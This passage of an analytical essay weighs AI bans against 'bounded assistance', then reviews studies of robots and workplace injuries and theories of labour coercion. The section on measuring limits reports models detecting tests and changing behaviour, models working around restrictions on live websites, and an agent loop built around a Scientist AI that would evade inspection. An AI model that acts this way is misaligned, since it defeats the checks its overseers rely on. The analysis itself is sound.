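| Protein-structure predictor | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Mine-inspection robot | Outside if it steers itself | Inside | Inside | Not a Scientist AI, but perhaps acceptable as a narrow agent |
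| Driverless taxi | Outside | Inside, one trip at a time | Inside, with careful management | Not a Scientist AI, but perhaps acceptable as a narrow agent |
| Agent that plans and runs drug experiments | Outside | Inside for a fixed set of experiments, outside for an open-ended search | Outside if it is also highly general | Outside if it is general, perhaps acceptable if it is narrow |

Nobody in this debate wants to stop biologists from using the protein predictor. It predicts a protein's likely shape from its amino acid sequence, and a biologist decides what to do with the result.

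The taxi fails Karnofsky's test because it steers itself. Bengio and colleagues are more lenient. They suggest that a narrow agent might run safely if its developers confine its actions to one domain, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. Their approach seems better here, because whether a system acts on its own is a poor guide to how much influence it has. Google Maps passes Karnofsky's test, yet Gwern points out that so many drivers follow its directions that it changes traffic across whole cities, sometimes for the worse.

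The rules diverge most on the drug agent. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse the results. Laboratories have confirmed several of their findings, but evidence that such systems can complete the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to better hypothesis, is still mostly anecdotal. Zitnik envisages the AI continually reviewing hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. That arrangement would satisfy Karnofsky's test. The same software would fail it if the scientists let the software order the chemicals and start the experiments itself, even though it was no more intelligent than before. Drexler's rule would still allow it to run forty specified experiments on a fixed budget, but not to search for a cure with no time limit. Under Aguirre's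 rule, whether the agent is allowed depends on whether it runs on a general model.

### Relief within the limits

The case for bounded assistance rests on three premises. Systems inside the limits must give most of the relief from suffering that unrestricted systems would give. Regulators must be able to measure whether a system is inside the limits. Companies and armies must obey the limits even when they could gain by breaking them. If all three are true, bounded assistance would lower the risk of catastrophe while giving up a modest amount of relief, and there would be little reason to prefer either a total ban or no limits.

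Aguirre supports the premise about relief, arguing that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI because the world already has millions of capable scientists and good tools would make them much more productive. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but replies that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. However, patients who die during the wait would miss those benefits.

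General agents now do much of the work that people once expected of narrow systems. Companies built large general models that can turn to translation, programming or mathematics as required, rather than training a separate system for each task, as it was natural to expect when Drexler published his report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code by September. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days in November, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and produce a run of other results.

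Limiting generality would therefore lose more of AI's benefits than seemed likely in 2019, because the permitted narrow systems might be well behind general ones even at the tasks they were built for. Limiting how people *use* general models might lose far fewer. A general model can still provide a bounded service, such as checking one batch of scans and then stopping. Mathematicians can also get most of the value of a proof without letting the system that found it act in the outside world. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies in the November work.

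A computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, whereas a biological experiment, as Zitnik observes, is slow, costly and only partly informative. Because experiments are slow, human approval adds relatively little delay to medical research. Suppose an experiment takes three weeks and a scientist spends a day deciding whether to run it. Removing the scientist would save less than 5% of the time. The proportional delay is far greater when a person has to approve every step of a job that takes seconds. A mine-inspection robot that loses its radio signal under a cracking roof can't wait for approval and has to move on its own to avoid being crushed.

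The premise about relief is therefore plausible for research, provided the limits apply to action and not to intelligence or generality. It is weaker for machines that are useful because they act quickly where people can't. Nobody has measured whether the overall share of relief would be "most".

### Measuring the limits

Aguirre wants developers to guarantee that a system will stay within its scope, and he defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already publish such figures for other dangerous machines. A taxi company, for example, can count crashes because its cars make millions of similar trips. No one has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so the probability would have to come from theory or from tests that resemble real conditions.

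One theoretical route is mathematical proof. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes that AI will extend this to larger ones, so that a developer could prove, for example, that an operator can always shut a system down. AI has become much better at proofs since he wrote, which makes his hope more realistic. But a property has to be stated exactly before anyone can prove it, and nobody knows how to do that for "will not mislead its user". Proofs are therefore more likely to help with shutdown than with honesty.

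Some limits are easy to measure, such as how much money a system may spend or how many steps it may take without approval. Generality and intelligence are harder to measure, for the same reason that lawmakers struggle to define superintelligence. A system's abilities also depend on the software around the model. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could ask even a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This loop is an agent, and an inspector who tested only the Scientist AI would miss it. Bengio's 2026 paper cites evidence that models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a test might make a system look safer than it is.

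A limit may fail even when everyone understands it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company judged the impact minimal, but in most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In September Anthropic had published an assessment of earlier, separate cybersecurity incidents, in which the models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given and some tried to end the task. That is partly reassuring but poses a difficulty for any design that relies on a narrow task, because a system can stick to its task and still do harm in a place where it should not be.

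After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A system with no internet connection cannot misuse one, so this kind of limit is much easier to check than whether a model follows its instructions. It also makes the system less useful. A drug-research agent without internet access can still analyse a laboratory's own results, but it can't look up newly published papers.

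### Competition and the pull towards agents

Gwern's essay is the best-known argument that people will not keep AI systems as tools. Part of the argument is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each financial trade, faster software can at most double the speed of trading, while a competitor who removes the person has no such limit. People can also become the weakest part of the system. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, they at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

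The other part concerns intelligence. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next, and each of these choices is a kind of action. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it act like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that.

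Gwern is right that an agent can in principle do whatever a tool can, but the agent's advantage may be small. His claim also assumes that the agent will hold back when it should, which the incidents Anthropic reported give reason to doubt. A business that has to pay for an agent's mistakes might prefer a slightly less capable tool.

Another reply is that most of the actions on Gwern's list are harmless. A program that chooses its own training examples is far less dangerous than one that can empty a bank account, and there are many options between giving advice and running unsupervised. Trading software already acts alone at great speed, but only within narrow limits. It is also possible that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, with agency added afterwards. Scientist AI depends on something like this being true. Gwern counters that models trained only to predict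 text turned out to be good at imitating agents, which is the problem that separating claims from facts is meant to solve.

These replies show that useful AI need not be unlimited, but they don't show that companies will respect a limit voluntarily. Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that AI leaders acknowledge the technology could be catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes an industry split over whether to even attempt a coordinated slowdown. Law can change the incentives within a country. Drug companies would make money faster if they could skip clinical trials, but most run them because they can't sell their drugs otherwise.

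Military competition is a harder case because no regulator has authority over both sides. Gwern describes the US Air Force struggling to keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, while operational pressure gradually turned human control into a rubber stamp. Aguirre argues that a race to AGI is self-defeating, because a system that nobody can control takes power from whichever country builds it. That argument should persuade a government that expects to lose control, but it will not persuade one that thinks it can keep control, or one that only wants an autonomous, clever drone swarm that is not very general. Aguirre's own rule might allow such a swarm. The premise about competition has the least support of the three, and it probably holds only where governments enforce the limits and can see that their rivals are doing the same.

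### Decisions that should stay with people

In late November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should ever give to machines. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) presented this as a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused his rivals of relying on slogans, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does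 not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

All of them said publicly that people should stay in charge. As Castro notes, the harder problem is separating machines that govern people from those that do people's work. Software that assigns hospital beds does clerical work, but it may also determine who gets treated.

Aguirre lists life-and-death decisions and judicial matters among the things people should be wary of automating. Taken literally, the first would rule out the driverless taxi, which has to brake for a child without consulting anyone. A more workable rule would let machines apply policies that only accountable people can set and withdraw. Regulators would decide how cautious the taxi must be. The drug agent could pick the next compound to test in a dish, but doctors and patients would decide whether anyone takes it. The inspection robot could report that a tunnel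 looks sound, and a manager answerable for the miners' safety would decide whether to send them in. Decisions to imprison or kill someone would stay with people even if a machine made fewer errors, because the person affected is entitled to an explanation from somebody who can be held responsible. People would also decide whether to expose bystanders to a risk they have not accepted.

People should also keep the power to change the limits, and they could lose that power without deciding to give it up. The Straits Times reports that Amodei has warned that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. ControlAI's draft requires human approval for automated AI research. When a model writes nine-tenths of the code, that approval is useful only if the person giving it has the time to read the proposal, the knowledge to understand it and the authority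 to refuse.

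## Whether machines make dangerous work safer

If a machine can inspect a cracked tunnel roof, nobody has to stand under it. Many opponents of bans on advanced AI argue that work injures and kills people on a vast scale, that machines can take over the worst tasks, and that a ban would leave people in harm's way. This argument holds only if the ban would forbid the machines that protect workers.

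### What harms people at work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates that work caused about 2.93 million deaths in 2019, nearly 7% of all deaths that year. Accidents caused 330,000 of them and disease caused the other 2.6 million, according to the ILO's *A call for safer and healthier working environments* (2023). Another 395 million workers were injured but survived.

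Preventing every fatal accident would therefore remove only about a ninth of the deaths. Whether machines could prevent the rest depends on the causes. A joint estimate by the ILO and the World Health Organization for 2016 attributes almost 745,000 deaths to working 55 hours a week or more, 450,000 to dust, gases and fumes, 363,000 to injuries and 209,000 to asbestos. (The figure for injuries differs from 330,000 because it comes from another year and another method.)

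Machines could prevent a good deal of lung disease as well as accidents, because a miner who steers a digger from a clean control room breathes no rock dust. Water sprays, ventilation and masks could also prevent much of this disease. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, so a robot introduced this year can protect demolition workers but not the retired shipbuilders who are dying now. Long hours are harder to fix with machines, because a machine shortens the working day only if the employer lets people go home earlier. UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early* (2026) reports a newer ILO estimate of more than 840,000 deaths a year linked to long hours, job insecurity, harassment and bullying. Robots could add to these deaths if they make people fear for their jobs.

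Injuries matter more when harm is measured in DALYs, each a year of healthy life lost. They accounted for 26.4 million DALYs in 2016, more than the 23.3 million from long working hours, probably because accident victims tend to be younger than people who die of heart disease. Heavy lifting, awkward postures and similar strains accounted for another 12.3 million. These strains kill hardly anyone but leave many people in pain, and machines are good at lifting.

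Much dangerous work happens where employers are unlikely to buy robots. The ILO counts about 2 billion people in informal work, often beyond the reach of safety inspectors. Only 8% of low-income countries have an up-to-date national safety programme. Guard rails, inspections and dust masks would save many of these workers without any AI.

### What happened when robots arrived

Most of the evidence comes from studies of industrial robots, which companies program to weld, paint, lift or pack. *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used injury records from American workplaces and a long-running survey of German households. *Robots as guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese cities, and *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) studied European manufacturing. *Lucy and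 the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared warehouses with and without robots. The warehouses were more than 140 Amazon sites in the United States, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

| Study | Setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gihleb and colleagues | US workplaces, mostly in hazardous industries, 2005–2011 | One standard deviation more robots: 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, from an average of 7.1 |
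| Luo and colleagues | Chinese cities, 2013–2019 | One standard deviation more robots: 0.100 fewer serious accidents and 0.0133 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 residents, from averages of 0.122 and 0.0351 |
| De Simone and colleagues | Manufacturing in 18 European countries, 2011–2019 | 10% more robots: 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths |
| Burtch and colleagues | Amazon warehouses, 2016–2020 | Robotic sites: 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones |

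A standard deviation is a common measure of how much places differ. In the American study it equals 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers.

Simply comparing factories that have robots with factories that don't could mislead, because a plant with a bad accident record might buy robots for that very reason. Gihleb and colleagues instead calculated each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1990, before most American robots arrived:

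exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry in 1990) × (robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

Suppose a fifth of a town's workers made cars in 1990, and carmakers nationwide later had 50 robots per 1,000 workers. Cars would then add 10 to the town's exposure, whether or not its own factory bought a robot. The researchers also predicted American exposure from the spread of robots in Europe, which accidents in an American town could not have influenced. As a check, they looked at injuries from 1996 to 2001 and found no difference in trend between areas that later gained many robots and those that gained few. This makes it more likely that the robots caused the later fall in injuries.

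**Severe and minor injuries.** The American fall was concentrated in manufacturing, where injuries dropped by about 28% for each standard deviation of exposure. Injuries that put people on restricted duties or moved them to another job became less common, but the study found no fall in injuries that kept people off work. Amazon's warehouses showed the opposite pattern. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* reports a fall in injuries severe enough to make employees miss work, such as broken bones, and a rise in minor ones, mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems.

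The machines do different jobs, which may explain part of the contrast. A factory robot often takes over a repetitive task completely, while a warehouse robot spares people the walking and heavy lifting but leaves them picking items all day. Record-keeping may also contribute, because when a firm finds light duties for an injured worker, a severe injury is counted as minor even though no injury was prevented.

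The warehouse percentages alone are not enough to tell whether total injuries rose, because that also depends on how many severe and minor injuries there were before the robots. If a site had 100 of each, the same percentage changes would leave it with 60 severe and 177 minor injuries, raising the total from 200 to 237. The total would fall only if the site started with fewer than about half as many minor injuries as severe ones. Most people would accept several sprains to avoid one crushed hand, so a higher total could still mean less suffering.

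An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal seems to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that Reveal found serious injuries were more than 50% more common at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without between 2016 and 2019. Both results could be true if Reveal counted injuries leading to light duties as serious, since Burtch and colleagues found that those injuries rose.

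**Deaths.** In China the number of industrial robots grew almost sixfold between 2013 and 2019, while the rate of workplace deaths fell by 51% and that of serious accidents by 82%. A 2026 summary by Luo, Tang and colleagues attributes 71% of the fall in deaths and 68.5% of the fall in accidents to robots. On those figures, robots lowered the death rate by about 36% of its 2013 level and the accident rate by about 56%. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025), an article about the Chinese study, describes the same percentages as a decline in deaths and a reduction in accidents, which makes the effect sound larger.

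Robots alone are unlikely to explain even these smaller figures. The study associates one more robot per 1,000 workers with 0.035 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 residents. If half of a city's residents work, that is one fewer death a year for every 14 robots. Each robot would have to eliminate the risk for about 70 workers who each faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying that year. Few factory jobs are that deadly, and a robot rarely replaces that many workers. Cities that gained robots probably also got newer factories and better managers, and the estimate may include some of their effect.

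The Chinese evidence that injuries fall as robot use rises is more convincing than the estimate of how much they fall. Chinese officials have reason to hide accidents, so the researchers also used a household survey and online searches for injury compensation. Both showed signs of fewer injuries where there were more robots, and the main result held when they left out cities with many miners. An Italian study, *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health* (2026), also found fewer fatal and non-fatal accidents, particularly among men.

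The estimated effect on deaths is far smaller in European manufacturing. The EU recorded 466 fatal accidents in manufacturing in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *Workplace deaths rise across EU in 2024 despite fewer non-fatal injuries* (2026). The first European estimate was a 0.066% reduction in deaths for each 10% increase in robots, so a 10% increase would prevent about one death every three years. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, a later account by one of the same researchers for the International Federation of Robotics, associates the increase in robots with reductions of 4.3% in the death rate and 3.2% in the injury rate. These figures are not per 10% increase, but the effect on deaths is now larger than the effect on injuries, whereas before it was about thirty times smaller. The European evidence on deaths therefore seems fragile.

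Robots may have increased workplace deaths in the United States. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, examined 33 states and found that a 10% increase in exposure to robots reduced non-fatal injuries by 0.9% but increased fatal ones by 1.3%. They calculate that this meant 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year from 1996 to 2010. Using standard money values for injuries and lives, they conclude that the extra deaths offset 14% to 27% of the benefit from fewer injuries.

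Robots that strike or crush people cannot explain 42 extra deaths a year. *Robotics in the Workplace*, from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, counts 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. If the increase is real, most of it must come from indirect effects, such as people moving into more dangerous jobs or rushing when they use other equipment. States are also large and varied, so something else that changed in the same states could be responsible.

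**Harm outside the workplace.** Gihleb and colleagues found that American areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots had 10.5% more deaths from drug or alcohol abuse. The growth in robots between 2005 and 2011 was much smaller than that and would imply an increase of about 3%. People in more exposed areas also reported more days of poor mental health, but there was no clear effect on suicide. The link with drug and alcohol deaths remained after the researchers accounted for competition from Chinese imports, which affected many of the same areas.

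The German part of the study followed 6,228 people for up to 22 years. Greater exposure to robots reduced the risk of disability by 5%, with no clear harm to mental health or life satisfaction. German manufacturers shed few workers because of robots, and new service jobs made up for much of the decline in factory work. The American deaths were therefore probably caused more by job loss, and the fear of it, than by working beside robots. They should still count when weighing the effects of robots on suffering, because a family's loss is no smaller when the death was not a workplace accident.

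### Safer tasks and faster work

Robots did not reduce injuries mainly by reducing the number of people at work. Gihleb and colleagues measured injuries per worker, so a smaller workforce would not by itself lower their figure. Luo and colleagues attribute less than 2% of the effect on Chinese accidents and deaths to lower employment, and find that most of the improvement came from people who stayed in the same occupation. A welder whose robot holds the torch, for example, has the same job but stands further from the heat and sparks.

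Other workers move to lighter jobs. In the American data, one standard deviation more exposure to robots reduced the share of people in the most physically demanding occupations by about 6%, and the German survey shows a similar shift of 4%. This helps workers who find lighter work at a wage they can live on. The oldest and least educated workers often have the most trouble finding such work, but in China they also had the largest reductions in injuries.

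A faster pace of work can cancel part of the safety gain. Before warehouse robots, workers walked to and from the shelves to fetch items, which rested their arms. Robots now bring the shelves to the workers, who can pick two or three times as many items an hour in some warehouses, according to George Mason University. The workers repeat the same shoulder movement all day. Minor injuries rose most sharply during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale, which suggests that speed was partly to blame. Workers on online forums called the robotic sites less exhausting but also described monotony and burnout.

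Managers set the pace of work, so a machine that helps people in one workplace can hurt them in another. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025), written by the researchers behind the European study, reports that robots improved safety only in high-tech industries. Low-tech industries have a large share of the accidents, but firms there compete mainly on cost and may use robots to make people work faster. The benefits were clearest in Finland, Denmark and Belgium, which have strong unions and worker protections. They were weaker in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Sweden, and the researchers found no significant effect in seven countries with weak protections, including Poland and Greece.

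New machines can also be dangerous while people learn to use them. *Robot application and occupational injuries* found that injuries in the Chinese province of Guangdong increased for the first two years after robots arrived, and then the effect disappeared or reversed. Stricter safety regulation reduced the early harm and in some cases eliminated it. This complicates the argument against a ban, since it suggests that enforcing safety rules may sometimes protect workers more than adding robots would.

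### From factory robots to advanced AI

The machines in these studies are ordinary industrial equipment. A welding arm repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, and many such robots cannot detect a person standing nearby. The Sanders-Casar and ControlAI bills would not ban these machines. Even a total ban might allow a welding arm, because repeating a movement takes no reasoning. All four studies end by 2020, before companies sold the general models that people now want to ban. The studies show that some machines make some work safer, but they cannot show that advanced AI would, or that banning it would cause injuries.

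The argument is more relevant to jobs that are too varied for a factory robot, such as mining, clearing landmines, cleaning up nuclear sites and fighting fires. The four studies provide little evidence about these jobs, because the American injury records exclude mining and the European study covers only manufacturing.

Remote control already keeps people away from some of the danger. Mining companies used driverless trucks in Australian iron mines well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and VoxDev reports that robots in Chinese mines place explosives and reinforce walls, although few mines use them. Landmine-clearance teams remotely drive armoured machines that detonate buried explosives, then usually check the ground by hand. Engineers at Fukushima used a remotely operated device in 2024 to retrieve a tiny first sample of melted fuel. Paris firefighters sent a remote-controlled machine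 into Notre-Dame cathedral during the 2019 fire.

Each of these jobs endangers the worker's body, but a person somewhere safe can do the reasoning. A machine can therefore save a life without advanced AI, as long as someone can see through its cameras and steer it. Better AI would not solve some of the remaining problems, such as radiation damage to the cameras.

Remote control can fail where rock or thick concrete blocks radio signals, and a machine that needs a full-time driver saves no wages, so a poor mine may keep sending people underground. More capable AI could let a robot that loses contact find its own way out, and let one operator supervise ten machines instead of driving one. Narrow systems could probably do much of this, since finding the way out of a tunnel does not require a general-purpose model. Software that spots landmines in drone photographs is also narrow and would stay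 legal under every current proposal.

General models could improve safety most on building sites and farms. Of the 3,367 people killed at work in the EU in 2024, 776 died in construction, 537 in transport and storage, and 466 in manufacturing, yet nearly all industrial robots are in factories. In 2016, the United States had about 13 robots per 1,000 workers in manufacturing and 0.2 per 1,000 elsewhere. A building site changes every day, so a robot there has to interpret unfamiliar scenes and respond to problems such as a missing plank. Some developers are trying to provide that ability with general models. Google DeepMind, for example, built its 2025 Gemini Robotics system on the model behind its chatbot.

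A ban could delay such robots. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop developers from training larger models to control the robots, and the bill's permanent rules could forbid a robot that runs on a model able to hack into computers. A roofing robot doesn't need to hack, so if developers can remove that ability without damaging the useful ones, the robot could go on sale. Bounded assistance would also suit this work, because a robot can have a fixed task, a fenced site and a switch that cuts its power.

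More capable robots could also cause new injuries. UN News (2025) lists malfunctions, unpredictable behaviour and design flaws among the dangers the ILO sees for people who work with or maintain robots. Workers can learn to avoid an arm that always makes the same movement, but a machine that plans its own route is harder to avoid unless it is very good at detecting people.

A ban could leave many work injuries unprevented, but this loss is modest beside the other quantities in the dispute. Work injuries account for 26.4 million DALYs a year. If forbidden AI would have prevented a tenth of them, beyond what permitted machines and better safety rules could prevent, a ten-year ban would mean the loss of about 26 million years of healthy life. In the invented example of a ban's effects, the total relief forgone was 2 billion years, nearly eighty times as much. Even if the forbidden systems would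 have prevented every work injury for ten years, the loss would be 264 million years. If a ban would lead to a loss of billions of years, most of that loss must therefore come from outside dangerous work, unless the ban lasts for generations.

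## Whether a ban would lead to forced or unsafe manual labour

Injury figures don't show whether the injured person chose the work. A free miner can, at least in principle, weigh the danger against the pay and leave, but a person in forced labour can't leave without risking punishment. The ILO has defined forced labour since 1930 as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" that the person did not offer to do voluntarily. Perhaps the most serious objection to a ban on thinking machines is that it would push people into forced labour, because somebody would have to do the work that machines no longer could.

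### Aristotle's shuttle and Wilde's machines

The idea that machines could make slavery unnecessary is more than two thousand years old. Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that if tools could do their own work on command, with a shuttle weaving and a plectrum playing the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

Aristotle was explaining why households owned slaves, not arguing for freeing them, and he went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature and better off with a master. He also separated tools that make things from possessions that help their owner to live, and he put slaves in the second group. By this reasoning, weaving machines alone would not have freed household servants, because a self-moving shuttle makes cloth but can't cook dinner or help an old man out of bed.

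In his 1891 political essay *The Soul of Man*, the playwright Oscar Wilde agreed with the Greeks that civilisation needs slaves, but he called human slavery "wrong, insecure, and demoralising" and wanted machines to take the slaves' place. The machines would work in coal mines, do all the sanitary work, stoke steamships, clean the streets and run messages on wet days. Engineers have since mechanised much of this work with machines that do not reason. Oil-fired boilers ended most stoking, and the telephone replaced most messengers.

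Wilde also noticed that when one man owns a machine that does the work of 500, the 500 lose their jobs and go hungry, so he thought machines would benefit everyone only if everyone owned them. The argument that AI will end drudgery needs some version of this condition too, because hungry people are easier to exploit.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to a ban, the argument depends on four premises about a particular job:

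1. Somebody must still do the work.
2. No machine that the ban permits can do it at an acceptable cost.
3. Free workers will not do it at the price employers offer.
4. The people in charge can coerce others into doing it.

All four premises have to be true of the same job. Suppose a city loses its street-cleaning robots. It could let the streets get dirtier, go back to a lorry with rotating brushes, or pay sweepers more. Forced labour would follow only if the city rejected all three options and also had prisoners or other captives it could force to sweep. The *Dune* prequels give the nobles of Poritrin, a slave-owning planet, both a taboo on thinking machines and a supply of captives, so the premises hold there.

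The third premise is easier to satisfy than it seems, because employers set the wage. Freedom United's *Former ICE detainees win settlement in decade-old forced labor case* (2026) describes a lawsuit by former immigration detainees who alleged that GEO Group, a company that runs detention centres in the United States, made them work under threat for as little as $1 a day. GEO settled just before the trial, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. But the case illustrates how forced labour can arise without a general shortage of workers, since many people would clean a building for an ordinary wage.

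Unsafe labour, unlike forced labour, does not require an employer to threaten anyone. A man may climb into a sewer because his children are hungry. If the work must be done and no permitted machine can do it, poverty and weak safety rules are enough to keep him doing it.

### How scarce labour affects coercion

A ban on machines that replace workers would leave labour scarcer than it would otherwise be. Economists disagree about whether scarcity makes coercion more likely. The best-known argument that it does is in Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969; journal version 1970), which starts from the history of Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later.

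Moscow was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates instead. But the conquest of the Volga had opened up so much good land that peasants were leaving the centre of the country. An estate without peasants earned nothing, and landowners who competed for peasants had to let them keep nearly everything they produced. The government responded by taking away the peasants' right to move, which let landowners keep whatever a peasant produced beyond what he needed to survive.

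Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can never all exist together, although any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, so most farms were small enough for one family to work. Russia had free land and idle landowners, so it had serfs. Which combination a country gets depends on its government, and Domar admitted that this seriously weakened his theory's power to predict. England fits his theory poorly, because serfdom did not return after the Black Death of 1348 even though workers became very scarce. He suggested that landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted the survivors to be free to move to their estates.

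Domar also explained why an owner might keep slaves even when free workers produce more. The owner will free them only if

free worker's output − slave's output > free worker's wage − cost of keeping a slave

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free worker produces goods worth 100 for a wage of 50, while a slave produces 80 and costs 20 to keep. The owner makes 50 from the free worker and 60 from the slave, so he keeps the slave. Better equipment might raise the free worker's output to 130, but if the wage also rose to 75, the owner would make only 55 and still prefer the slave. A machine that replaced the slave and produced the same 80 would have to cost less than 20, which is far below the free worker's wage. This helps to explain why forced labour often survives beside machines that could do the work.

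**When scarcity helps workers.** Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a mathematical model in which scarce labour can either raise or lower coercion. An employer spends money on coercion, which might mean armed guards, confiscated passports or a helpful local judge, and offers the worker a contract. A worker who refuses can escape to the best alternative available, called the outside option, but the employer's coercion makes leaving more painful. The employer therefore has to offer only

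wage for successful work = reward for effort + outside option − coercion

A worker whose effort fails gets no wage and may be punished. Each extra unit of coercion saves the employer a unit of wages whenever the work succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, the average saving is half a unit, and the employer will add coercion until the next unit costs more than that. If harder work raises the success rate to 80%, the average saving rises to 0.8 units, so the employer uses more coercion. Employers whose goods are more valuable want more effort and therefore coerce more. Workers with poor alternatives accept worse terms, so employers can demand more effort from them, which also makes coercion more worthwhile.

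Labour scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable. This is the effect Domar had in mind. But scarcity also raises wages in free employment, which gives coerced workers better alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that scarcity increases coercion overall only if it raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of those alternatives.

Escape is less useful where many other employers also use force. In the model,

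outside option = wage in free work − γ ÷ (1 − γ) × average coercion

where γ is the chance that an escaped worker ends up with another coercive employer. If that chance is one in two, each unit of average coercion lowers the outside option by one unit. If it is four in five, each unit lowers it by four. Coercion can therefore keep itself going in a region where it is already common, even when employers are short of workers.

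In *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Klein and Ogilvie (2018) tested Domar's theory using eighteenth-century records from 11,670 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Serfs there owed their lords unpaid work, some of it with their own animals. In about three-quarters of the villages, 10% more land per household was associated with roughly 2% to 3.4% more forced labour without animals. For forced labour with animals, the increase was 5% to 10% in nearly all villages. Lords could detect hidden animals more easily than hidden people, and serfs had few other profitable uses for an ox.

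Nearby towns did almost nothing to reduce coercion. Bohemian towns were small, and their citizens restricted the crafts and trades open to serfs. In villages with very few people, coercion rose less steeply, because serfs needed most of their time to survive.

This is good evidence that scarcity can intensify coercion in a society that already permits it. It doesn't show that scarcity would create serfdom where the law protects a worker's right to leave, because every village in the sample was a serf village. If a ban made labour scarcer, the main effect in a country with free movement and honest courts would be higher wages, but where employers hold migrants' passports, they could gain more from keeping those migrants captive.

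Under the model, advanced AI could also make coercion worse. If AI took over so much office work that millions of people had to compete for manual jobs, wages for those jobs would fall and workers would have less to gain by leaving a bad employer. A ban would protect their outside options. Nobody knows whether that protection would outweigh the benefit of having machines do the worst jobs.

### Six cases of machines and coercion

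**The cotton gin.** In 1794, Eli Whitney patented his gin, a machine that pulls cotton fibre from the seeds. A person working by hand could clean about a pound of short-fibred cotton a day, while a small gin could clean about fifty. But no practical machine could pick the cotton until well into the twentieth century, so cheaper cleaning made each picker more valuable. Domar writes that the gin greatly increased the profitability of slavery. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Rising demand from British mills also contributed to this growth, as did settlers seizing new land to grow cotton on.

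A machine that replaces workers at one stage of production can therefore increase coercion at the next. For example, if advanced AI made batteries much cheaper to design, demand for hand-dug cobalt might rise. In that case, the ban would reduce forced labour.

From 1942, the Bracero programme admitted Mexican men to the United States to work temporarily on farms. The government ended it in 1964, hoping that farms would hire Americans at higher wages. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied heavily on the programme with states that had not. It found that excluding almost half a million workers had no detectable effect on farm wages or employment. Farms adopted machines that needed fewer workers, and some changed what they grew. California's tomato growers switched almost entirely to mechanical harvesters within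 a few years.

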